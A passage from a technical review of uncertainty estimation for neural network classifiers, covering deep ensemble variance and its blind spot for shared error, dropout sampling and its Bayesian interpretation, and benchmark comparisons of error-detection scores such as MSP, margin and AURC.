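| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.045 |

The first two rows have the same average, so no score computed from the average can distinguish them. In the first row, both members assign equal probability to the two answers, as they might for a blurred photograph. In the second, each assigns all the probability to a different answer, so one must be wrong. A monitor that used only mutual information would pass the first input, even though an answer to a truly ambiguous input is wrong half the time. A monitor that used total entropy would flag both. Mutual information is more useful for choosing the next step,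 such as whether to collect more training data.

The last column adds up the variance of each class probability across members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe this as an alternative to mutual information that replaces entropy with a squared-error measure. They compared several scores on 14 benchmarks and found that those computed from the same predictions could behave quite differently.

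### Shared error

Ensemble variance has a limit that follows from simple algebra. Let the members predict $\mu_m$ and let the true value be $y$. Each member's error is the sum of two parts:

$$\mu_m - y = (\mu_m - \bar\mu) + (\bar\mu - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members leaves a cross term, $2(\bar\mu - y)$ times the average of $\mu_m - \bar\mu$. That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. So

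$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - y)^2 = (\bar\mu - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

In words, the average member error equals the ensemble's error plus the ensemble variance.

Suppose the two models in an ensemble predict 2 and 4, and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 64 and 36, which average 50. The ensemble predicts the mean, 3, so its squared error is 49, and the variance of the two predictions is 1. The models' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance (50 = 49 + 1). A monitor that doesn't have the true value can observe only the variance, so it can't detect the error the models share, which accounts for the other 49.

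If the true value were 3, the same two predictions would still have a variance of 1, but the ensemble would be exactly right. Variance doesn't depend on $y$, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Although high variance guarantees that the members have a high average error, low variance places no upper limit on the error. Adding members doesn't help, because if training tends to produce predictions scattered around 3, the hundredth network's prediction will probably be near 3 too.

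The identity also holds for class probabilities. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) states it for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. If two members classify the tipped fire truck as a school bus with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94 and give the remainder to "fire truck", their average Brier score is 1.8440, close to the maximum of 2. The ensemble's score is 1.8432, and the difference of 0.0008 is the variance.

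#### Where shared error can still show up

Members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, training data and training method, so anything in these that biases one network tends to bias the others in the same direction. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) illustrates this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and flattens out on the right, where the data are noisy. The ensemble failed to learn the oscillations, yet the variance among its members stayed low on the left. The variance that each member predicted there was much too high, as if the data were noisy.

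The loss for numerical predictions explains the second result. If a network's predicted mean is stuck at $\mu$, its expected loss is lowest when its predicted variance equals its average squared error, which is the noise variance plus the squared distance from $\mu$ to the true mean. If all members predict a mean of 3 for training examples whose true mean is 10 and whose noise variance is 1, each should learn to predict a variance of 50. The total variance then does signal the shared error, although the increase appears in the part that is supposed to measure noise.

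This is another reason for a monitor to use the total rather than the ensemble variance alone. But the total helps only with errors that the members also make during training. Training doesn't teach them to output a large variance for an unfamiliar input that they will all get wrong. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, on held-out data or with expert judgement. Language models also share errors, and measurements of this are covered in a later section.

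### Why random starts lead to different answers

A model with two weights shows how identical data can produce different predictions. It predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and in every training example $x_2$ is zero. Training brings $w_1$ to the same value in every member. It never changes $w_2$, which has no effect on the loss, so each member keeps its random starting value. If those values have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the ensemble variance for a new input is

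$$\alpha^2 x_2^2$$

It is zero for inputs like the training data and grows as the unfamiliar component grows, which is what a monitor needs.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version for linear models with more weights than training examples, and points out the drawback that the size of the variance depends on $\alpha$, a training setting. With the same data and the same truth, the variance for $x_2 = 3$ is 0.09 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 9 if $\alpha$ is 1. As with evidence scores, the absolute value has no meaning of its own, but here the ranking of inputs is the same in both cases.

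A deep network's loss has many separate low regions, or basins, and the starting weights and the order of the training examples determine which one the network reaches. Networks in different basins all fit the training data but may generalize differently to other inputs.

Separately trained models can have different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items by combining information from their neighbours, and separately trained ones can end up computing almost the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that these networks agreed with each other even under distribution shift, where their errors grew. Combining them improved the likelihood of the correct answers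 under shift by less than 3%.

### Diversity collapse

Ensemble members can also become more alike during training. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) trained 100 members on photographs from ten classes and tracked the variance of their class probabilities. The variance started high and fell close to zero by the end of training. A monitor using that ensemble would have had almost no disagreement to measure.

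These were last-layer ensembles, in which the members have separate final layers but share the rest of the network. The collapse didn't happen in every experiment, and the team did not test fully separate networks. Members that share features have fewer ways to differ, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about last-layer ensembles, which take less compute than separate networks.

Young shows that disagreement among separately trained networks can collapse too, using a problem built for the purpose. A hidden coin determines whether the correct label is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the available data never reveal how it landed, so the best prediction is 0.5. Not knowing how the coin landed accounts for 0.368 nats of uncertainty, measured as mutual information, throughout training. Disagreement among eight small networks nevertheless fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035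 at the end, because good training leads every network to predict close to 0.5. A monitor that used total entropy would still flag this prediction, since 0.5 has the highest possible entropy for two classes, but one that used only mutual information would miss it.

Disagreement among separately trained models may understate uncertainty more as the models grow, because a wide network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each ensemble member is the average of ten independent networks, the variance between members is only a tenth of the variance between single networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), which proposes this hypothesis about wide networks, demonstrates the effect of averaging and finds a similar loss of disagreement among wider networks.

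### What ensemble variance estimates

A frequentist, in statistics, measures uncertainty by asking how much a result would change if someone repeated the whole procedure. Repeating the training of a network could change two things: the sample of training data $D$ and the random seed $s$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The variance of the prediction $f$ splits accordingly:

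$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[f]\big)$$

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so the variance among them leaves out the variation that would come from training on different datasets. Jiménez and colleagues checked this on an artificial curve by training ten networks on each of 20 newly drawn datasets. The variance of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was lower than the variance over all 200 networks.

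Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much is missing. They made several versions of each training set by randomly weighting the examples, a form of the bootstrap, and trained an ensemble on each version. This let them split the mutual information score into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. The table shows the data part and an ordinary ensemble's score, each relative to the part due to seeds.

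| Task | Data part | Ordinary ensemble | Rank correlation of ensemble score with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles, 4 classes | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seeds accounted for roughly two thirds to four fifths of the total, and an ordinary ensemble captured most of that share. Jain and Bates suggest that engineers who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from adding ensemble members than from collecting data. Adding members makes the averaged prediction more stable but doesn't make the members agree more, so the disagreement score will not fall.

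They also connect the bootstrap score to Bayesian uncertainty. With two classes and plenty of data, the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $v$ is the variance of its estimate, which shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a score of 0.0008 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0102 at $p = 0.98$, so the same wobble counts for much more when the true outcome is nearly certain. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap score approaches the Bayesian one as data accumulate, and conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of a sound estimate.

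The conclusion goes further than the proof supports. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth, that the data eventually determine its parameters, and that training finds the exact best fit to each reweighted dataset. If that fit were exact and unique, the seed would make no difference, so the theorem leaves out the seed variation that dominates in the experiments. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and Young's hidden coin is a case where the data never determine the parameters. The measurements in the table don't depend on the theorem, and they show that a disagreement score in practice mostly reflects sensitivity to the seed.

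### Whether one larger model would do as well

Five networks have five times as many parameters as one, so it is fair to compare them with a single network of similar total size. Abe and colleagues made this comparison in two ways. They first examined 13 ensembles of image classifiers on ordinary test images and on shifted images of the same classes. Ensemble variance was higher on the shifted images, as many researchers had reported. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost the same on both kinds. Variance therefore added little to what the members' own uncertainty already indicated about whether an image was shifted. The shifted images all belonged to familiar classes, so the test doesn't show whether variance adds more when the class is new.

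The second comparison was between an ensemble of four copies of a standard network and one wider network that performed equally well. Both improved over a single standard network on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about what it would be between two equally good ensembles.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses random-feature models, which are simplified networks that train only their last layer. It proves that if each model has more features than there are training examples and is trained without regularisation, the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance among the models is then the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so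 it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity. If the features are assumed to follow a Gaussian distribution, a common simplification, the variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but with more realistic features the two can differ substantially.

This result means that the shared error in the earlier identity is also the error of an infinitely wide model. In the example with predictions of 2 and 4, that model would predict 3 if the two members were representative. Its error would be the shared error of 49, which neither greater width nor more members would remove.

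*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020), by contrast, found that splitting one wide network into several thinner, independent ones improved performance once the memory budget was large enough. Abe and colleagues also accept that training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance. Their results are stronger evidence against treating disagreement as a separate signal than against ensembling itself. For inputs from familiar classes, an engineer who can train a larger network and use its confidence score may lose little by not using an ensemble.

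### Costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ training runs, $M$ sets of stored weights and $M$ passes for every input. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that running the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation or storage. The resources needed to train large models are often prohibitive, according to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025).

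A small ensemble also gives a noisy score. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance estimated from $M$ members is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ times the true variance. This error is 71% of the true variance with five members, 47% with ten and 14% with 100. Five members may therefore be too few to rank inputs reliably by variance, even if they are enough to improve accuracy.

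Several designs reduce the computation by producing all the members' predictions within one model. Wang and colleagues list batch, masked and packed ensembles, and dropout sampling is a still simpler substitute. Some studies of medical images instead reuse the models from cross-validation, a routine test that trains several models, each leaving out a different part of the data, and treat their disagreement as if it came from a deep ensemble. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) argues that the two are different. Members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, whereas cross-validation models train on different subsets. Their disagreement therefore includes some of the data variance that a deep ensemble misses, but each model has fewer examples to learn from, and a threshold set for one kind of ensemble may not suit the other.

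## Variance under dropout

Dropout sampling gets several answers from one trained network instead of training several networks. It uses dropout, a common training technique that sets each unit in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, at each training step. This reduces overfitting by keeping the network from depending on particular combinations of units. After training, engineers ordinarily turn dropout off and scale down the units' outputs to match the average that later layers received in training. With a dropout rate of 0.2, they multiply the outputs by 0.8.

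Dropout sampling instead leaves dropout on:

1. Run the network on the input with a random set of units switched off.
2. Repeat this $T$ times, drawing a new set each time.
3. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty score.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced this use of dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They drew their graphs with 1,000 runs but found that about ten gave a reasonable estimate. They pointed out that the runs can be done in parallel and so need not take longer than a single run. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, reply that small devices may lack the capacity for parallel runs. Applying dropout only before the last layer takes less computation, because the rest of the network runs only once. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this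 version improves on ordinary softmax scores but recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout sampling.

### Summarising the runs

For numerical predictions, the usual score is the predictive variance. If run $t$ outputs $\hat y_t$ and the runs average $\bar y$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat y_t - \bar y)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau}$$

The second term is the noise variance that the model assumes in the data. Outputs of 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.5, so adding an assumed noise variance of 0.2 gives a predictive variance of 0.7. As Weiss and Tonella note, the second term is the same for every input, so a monitor can leave it out without changing the ranking of inputs.

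For classification, the averaged softmax is the mean of the runs' class probabilities, and its largest value serves as a confidence score. The variation ratio is the share of runs whose predicted class differs from the most common one, so if 40 of 50 runs predict the same class, it is 0.2. Entropy and the mutual information score work as they do for a deep ensemble, with runs in place of members.

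The table compares three inputs, each run 50 times through a classifier with two classes. The variance is that of the first class's probability.

| Probability of the first class | Averaged softmax | Variation ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 in all 50 runs | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 in 40 runs, 0.45 in 10 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| 0.90 in 40 runs, 0.10 in 10 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.102 |

The variation ratio does not show that the first input is almost a tie, and it does not distinguish the other two, although their variances differ by a factor of 64. It is also noisy with few runs. If the true ratio is 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 runs and 0.13 with ten.

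### Three kinds of ensemble

The term "dropout ensemble" can cause confusion, because engineers can combine dropout with separate training in several ways.

| | Trained networks | Passes per input | What differs between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout ensemble | 1 | $T$ | Which units are off |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | The trained weights |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | $M$ | $M \times S$ | Both |

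In the last row, each of $M$ separately trained networks runs $S$ times with dropout on. Several networks trained with dropout but run with it off at inference form an ordinary deep ensemble.

Suppose one network's runs give 2 and 4, and a second network's runs give 6 and 8. The variance within each network is 1, and the variance between their means, 3 and 7, is 4. The variance of all four outputs is 1 + 4 = 5. A monitor that samples only the first network would measure a variance of 1 and miss the disagreement between the two networks.

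In *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi (2024) calls the combination of dropout sampling and an ensemble a mixture of Monte Carlo dropout. In tests on four datasets, the mixture separated right from wrong answers better than a single network, dropout sampling or a deep ensemble, but it increased calibration error and running time. The mixture kept the accuracy of the underlying ensemble, while dropout sampling alone kept the accuracy of a single network.

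### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani presented dropout sampling as approximate Bayesian inference. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. Each random set of units is therefore a random draw of the network's weights, and dropout defines a probability distribution $q$ over weights.
2. One standard way to approximate a posterior is to choose, from a family of simpler distributions, the one with the smallest KL divergence from it. This is equivalent to minimising
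$$-\int q(w) \log p(Y \mid X, w)\, dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$
where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and answers and $p(w)$ is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises departure from the prior.
3. Estimating the first term with one random set of units per training example, and approximating the second, gives the usual loss for dropout training with weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights.
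4. Ordinary dropout training has therefore already fitted $q$, and each run with dropout on draws a sample from it.

The Bayesian model behind this argument is a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built up in layers. The match between the two losses also requires a particular amount of weight decay,

$$\lambda = \frac{k\, l^2}{2N\tau}$$

where $k$ is the probability that a unit stays on, $l$ is a setting of the prior and $N$ is the number of training examples. If the other settings stay fixed, weight decay has to shrink as the dataset grows.

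Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method with a digit classifier and 12 images of a 1, each rotated further than the one before. The classifier called the first five "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". Over 100 runs, the logits of the competing classes overlapped for the images in the middle, and the softmax probabilities varied widely, which would justify asking a person for the label.

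Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, make one of the main technical criticisms of this reading, although Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument for it. They report that some of the priors involved are improper, meaning that they do not integrate to one, and can leave the true posterior undefined. They also find that the quantity to minimise can be ill-defined.

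### A rate set by hand

The spread of the runs depends on the dropout rate, which engineers usually choose for accuracy. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a network so small that the effect has an exact formula. It estimates the mean of some measurements by adding up the contributions of $d$ units. If training uses squared error without weight decay, and each unit stays on with probability $k$, every unit learns the same contribution:

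$$\theta = \frac{\bar y}{1 + k(d-1)}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the measurements. The runs have a mean of $dk\theta$ and a variance of $dk(1-k)\theta^2$. With ten units and measurements that average 10, the results are:

| Dropout rate | Contribution per unit | Mean of the runs | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 9.89 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 9.76 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 9.09 | 8.26 |

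The data are the same in every row, but the variance at a dropout rate of 0.5 is almost eight times the variance at 0.1. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used dropout sampling to predict how volunteers would classify galaxies, also notes that higher rates give higher uncertainty on average.

Gal and Ghahramani reported that their networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began training with different amounts of uncertainty but ended with almost the same amount. Training can compensate for the dropout rate by changing the weights, but it doesn't always do so, as the small network shows.

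A monitor may tolerate this dependence if it only has to rank inputs. Suppose dropout acts on a single layer and the output is a weighted sum of that layer's units. If unit $i$ has value $h_i$ and weight $w_i$, the variance at dropout rate $r$ is

$$r(1-r) \sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

Changing the dropout rate $r$ without retraining multiplies every input's variance by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and operators would only need to reset the threshold. The scaling is not exactly uniform for deeper networks or softmax outputs, and retraining at a new rate also changes the weights.

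The formula also shows that dropout variance depends on the sizes of the individual contributions, not directly on how unfamiliar the input is. At a rate of 0.5, an output of 10 has a variance of 2.5 if it comes from ten contributions of 1, but 25 if it comes from a single contribution. An unfamiliar input that barely activates any units would have a low variance. The type of unit also matters. Using a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, Gal and Ghahramani found that uncertainty kept growing away from the training data with rectified linear units, whose values can increase without limit, but stayed bounded with units whose values level off.

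### Spread that need not shrink with more data

In the small network, the variance depends on the measurements only through their average. For the same average and a dropout rate of 0.5, it would be 8.26 after ten measurements or ten thousand. If each measurement had a noise variance of 1, Bayesian updating from a flat prior would give a variance of 0.1 after ten measurements and 0.0001 after ten thousand.

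Osband and colleagues also prove that, for any network, duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average over the examples. They call this result somewhat contrived. The proof also assumes fixed weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's argument requires weight decay to shrink as $N$ grows. But the small network has no weight decay and its spread still does not shrink, so adjusting weight decay would not remove the problem.

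In a test with two hidden layers of 20 units, the spread again failed to converge as data accumulated, while bootstrap networks gave more sensible results. This matters when a system uses random runs to choose actions. Osband's team prove that such a system, given a simple choice between two options, can keep picking the worse one at a steady rate no matter how much experience it has.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) had made almost the opposite complaint, that dropout's uncertainty collapsed nearly to zero around noisy training data. The two complaints are compatible if the spread depends more on the network than on the data. In the small network, the standard deviation relative to the mean is

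$$\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{dk}}$$

At a dropout rate of 0.5, this spread is 0.32 with ten units and 0.03 with 1,000. A wider network can therefore have a much smaller spread without training on more data.

### Learned dropout rates

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed dropout rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which eventually makes those predictions worse. They therefore learn each layer's rate during training. To do this, they replace the on-off choice for each unit with a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1, so that a small change in the rate produces a small change in the loss.

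The loss then needs a term that the ordinary version can omit. For a layer with $K$ units and dropout rate $r$, this term is proportional to

$$-\frac{K}{N}\big[-r \log r - (1-r)\log(1-r)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is largest at $r = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5. Its influence shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows, and the need to fit the data then pushes the rate down.

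The team tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, as it should with more data. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) reports that the learned rates converge to the same values whatever the starting rates, which addresses the criticism that the rates are chosen by hand.

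Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but object that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. Learning the rate also requires changes to training, so engineers cannot apply it to a finished network. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests a post-training correction for a variant of dropout that multiplies units by random noise instead of switching them off. Engineers choose the noise level using held-out data, which can reduce how much the network underestimates uncertainty.

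### Variation around one solution

Even when the dropout rate is learned, every run uses the same trained weights. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* objected early on that dropout "only perturbs locally from a single neural network fit". According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Fort and colleagues supported this in 2020 by showing that dropout samples stay around a single basin, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout sampling tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data, though they describe it as a widely used baseline.

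Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, study dropout in a ten-weight model whose exact posterior is known. Dropout can keep or remove each weight, which gives 1,024 ($2^{10}$) possible models. None is the true model, so the dropout distribution assigns the true model zero probability. Le Folgoc and colleagues also argue that the many peaks Gal and Ghahramani described in their distribution are an artefact. Each peak is the same fitted set of weights with some set to zero, and the peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one.

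The zero probability is a stronger objection to calling dropout Bayesian than to using its variance as a score. A deep ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to all but five settings of the weights, and it can still be a useful monitor. The more serious limitation for a monitor is that the thinned networks all come from one fitted network, so if that network has learned a mistaken rule, they are likely to share it.

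### Dropout scores on adversarial images

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared dropout scores with a single network's margin on four image classifiers: LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, NIN and ResNet-20 for photographs in ten classes, and MobileNet for ImageNet. For each classifier, they took 9,000 images that it classified correctly and made 9,000 adversarial versions with each of four attacks. They used 50 dropout runs per digit and 100 per photograph.

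They tested the ordinary variation ratio and the share of runs that disagree with the answer the network gives with dropout off, labeled "original-answer ratio" in the table. The table lists each score's AUROC, averaged over the four attacks.

| Network | Margin | Original-answer ratio | Variation ratio | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
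| NIN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MobileNet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The margin, which needs only one pass, was the best score in all 16 combinations of network and attack, and the original-answer ratio came second every time. If the full network is wrong and every dropout run gives the correct class, the ordinary ratio is 0 but the original-answer ratio is 1, so the original-answer ratio can detect an error that the ordinary ratio misses.

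The margin had an advantage in this test because many attacks stop soon after the predicted class changes, when the top two classes are still nearly tied. For ResNet-20, the mean margin was 0.945 on ordinary images and 0.016 on images from one of the attacks. Failures that automated testing tools produced through random changes had much larger mean margins, from 0.39 to 0.57. The AUROC test also left out ordinary images that the networks misclassified, so it does not show how well the scores detect natural errors.

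The share of dropout runs that disagreed with the network's answer varied widely between networks. On correctly classified images, it was about 30% for LeNet-5 and 7% for ResNet-20, although LeNet-5 was the more accurate classifier (99.0% against 86.9%). A 30% disagreement rate therefore does not mean a 30% chance of error, and a threshold set for one network may not suit another.

In the search for unusual inputs mentioned earlier, Zhang's team looked for images on which the margin and the original-answer ratio disagree, and for wrong answers that neither score flags. They started from 200 correctly classified images per network. They treated margins below 0.3 as low and above 0.7 as high, and ratios below 0.4 as low and above 0.6 as high. The table shows how many images of each kind they found.

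| Network | Low margin, low ratio (right / wrong) | High margin, high ratio (right / wrong) | High margin, low ratio (wrong only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 124 / 18 | 130 / 46 | 1 |
| NIN | 176 / 22 | 10 / 184 | 165 |
| ResNet-20 | 168 / 32 | 11 / 181 | 93 |
| MobileNet | 83 / 5 | 70 / 11 | 74 |

An image can therefore be uncertain by margin but not under dropout, or the reverse. When the two scores disagreed, the dropout score was usually the better guide for NIN and ResNet-20, which classified most images with a low ratio correctly and misclassified most with a high ratio. But LeNet-5 and MobileNet correctly classified most images with a high margin and a high ratio, so the dropout score would have raised false alarms. The counts come from a deliberate search for such images, so they do not measure how often these occur in practice.

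A monitor that raised an alarm when either score was suspicious would catch the wrong answers in the first two groups, but not those in the last column. For NIN, the search found an image of this last kind from 165 of the 200 starting points. These images had an average margin of 0.98, and only about a quarter of the dropout runs gave a different answer from the wrong one.

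## Comparisons of the signals on the same tasks

No score did best in every test described so far. A single network's margin beat dropout scores in Zhang's, while dropout sampling beat MSP and ConfidNet in one of Corbière's tests. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different failures and measured success differently. Jaeger and colleagues found such conflicts throughout the literature and traced them to three flaws in how researchers test scores.

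### Why published rankings conflict

Researchers in four fields pursue the same goal but use separate tests. Studies of misclassification usually report AUROC for detecting errors on ordinary inputs, while studies of unfamiliar inputs report how well a score separates them from familiar ones. Studies of selective classification report risk and coverage, and studies of predictive uncertainty often use measures that mix ranking with calibration. Methods from different fields are therefore seldom compared. ConfidNet and two other learned confidence scores work in similar ways, but Jaeger's team was the first to compare the three.

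Most tests also cover too few kinds of failure. They use either ordinary errors or new classes, and leave out changes of appearance.

The last flaw is testing whether a score detects unusual inputs when the aim is to detect errors. Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 50 sharp images wrong and 15 of 50 blurred ones. A score that is 1 for every blurred image and 0 for every sharp one detects blur with an AUROC of 1, but detects errors with an AUROC of only 0.66. A monitor that used this score would withhold 35 correct answers and let 5 errors through.

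Detecting new classes is nearly the same task as detecting wrong answers, since every answer about a new class is wrong. But a score still does better on the usual test if it rates wrong answers about familiar images as reliable. Jaeger's team removed those answers from its new-class tests.

### How a worse classifier can earn a better AUROC

Even a test on real errors can be misleading if the method changes the classifier. The ten predictions used earlier to explain AUROC had errors at ranks 3, 7 and 10. Suppose a new training method leaves all ten confidences unchanged but also makes the answers at ranks 8 and 9 wrong.

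| Classifier | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | Excess AURC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 7, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.136 | 0.201 |
| Retrained | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.078 | 0.256 |

The two extra errors have low confidence, so they are easy to detect, and 22 of the 25 failure-success pairs are now ranked correctly. Although the classifier has become worse, AUROC and excess AURC both improve, and only plain AURC gets worse.

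When Jaeger's team repeated the comparison of ConfidNet and dropout sampling on two photograph datasets, one with 10 classes and one with 100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, as its inventors had reported. But dropout sampling made the classifier more accurate and had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets (0.0052 against 0.0053, and 0.067 against 0.073).

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) made the opposite objection in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. An ensemble is usually more accurate than one network, so its risk-coverage curve is lower even if its score ranks errors no better. They therefore preferred AUROC and kept the classifiers as similar as possible. AURC is suited to choosing between complete systems, and AUROC to choosing a score for a fixed classifier. Some newer work, such as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a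 new hospital?* (2026), reports both.

Rounding can also distort a comparison. Computers commonly store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values extremely close to 1. With two classes, MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17.3, so gaps of 18 and 30 get the same score. For a vision transformer (ViT) on the ten-class photographs, MSP's AUROC was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. A new method could appear to beat MSP by nine points solely because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. By preventing ties, temperature scaling can improve the ranking even where it would not change it in exact arithmetic.

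### Softmax scores against newer methods

The 2022 benchmark by Jaeger's team used six image collections: wildlife camera images, tissue slides, images in 13 broad categories, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and house numbers. The team trained small convolutional networks and ViTs, then tested them on ordinary images, images with a changed appearance and images from new classes. The scores included MSP, entropy, maximum logit, several dropout scores based on 50 runs, ConfidNet and the two similar methods. For the ViT, the team also tested a feature distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class. The benchmark did not test evidential networks or deep ensembles.

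The table shows some of the results as AURC multiplied by 1,000, which is the number of errors per 1,000 accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The dropout score is the largest class probability after averaging over the runs.

| Test | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, dropout | ViT, MSP | ViT, dropout | ViT, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
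| The same, corrupted | 93 | 81 | 9.8 | 18 | 16 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Tissue slides, new sites | 143 | 151 | 63 | 304 | 95 |
| Wildlife cameras | 62 | 53 | 86 | 113 | 188 |
| Wildlife cameras, new classes | 217 | 180 | 267 | 163 | 360 |
| Photographs, 100 classes, plus new classes | 312 | 311 | 238 | 240 | 219 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no newer method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their baseline was either plain MSP or its dropout average, and one of the two was best or close to best on everything except new classes. However, the choice between them matters. Dropout improved the convolutional networks' AURC on ordinary images in all six collections, but it made the ViT's AURC much worse on tissue slides from new sites (304 with dropout and 63 without). AURC alone does not show whether dropout made the ViT less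 accurate on those slides or ranked its errors badly.

On new classes that looked very different from the training data, maximum logit usually did better than MSP. For a convolutional network trained on 100 classes and tested on images from another photograph collection, maximum logit scored 270 and MSP scored 321, where lower is better. The ViT's feature distance did even better on some new classes, but it did badly on the wildlife camera images, whether or not the classes were familiar.

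#### Medical images

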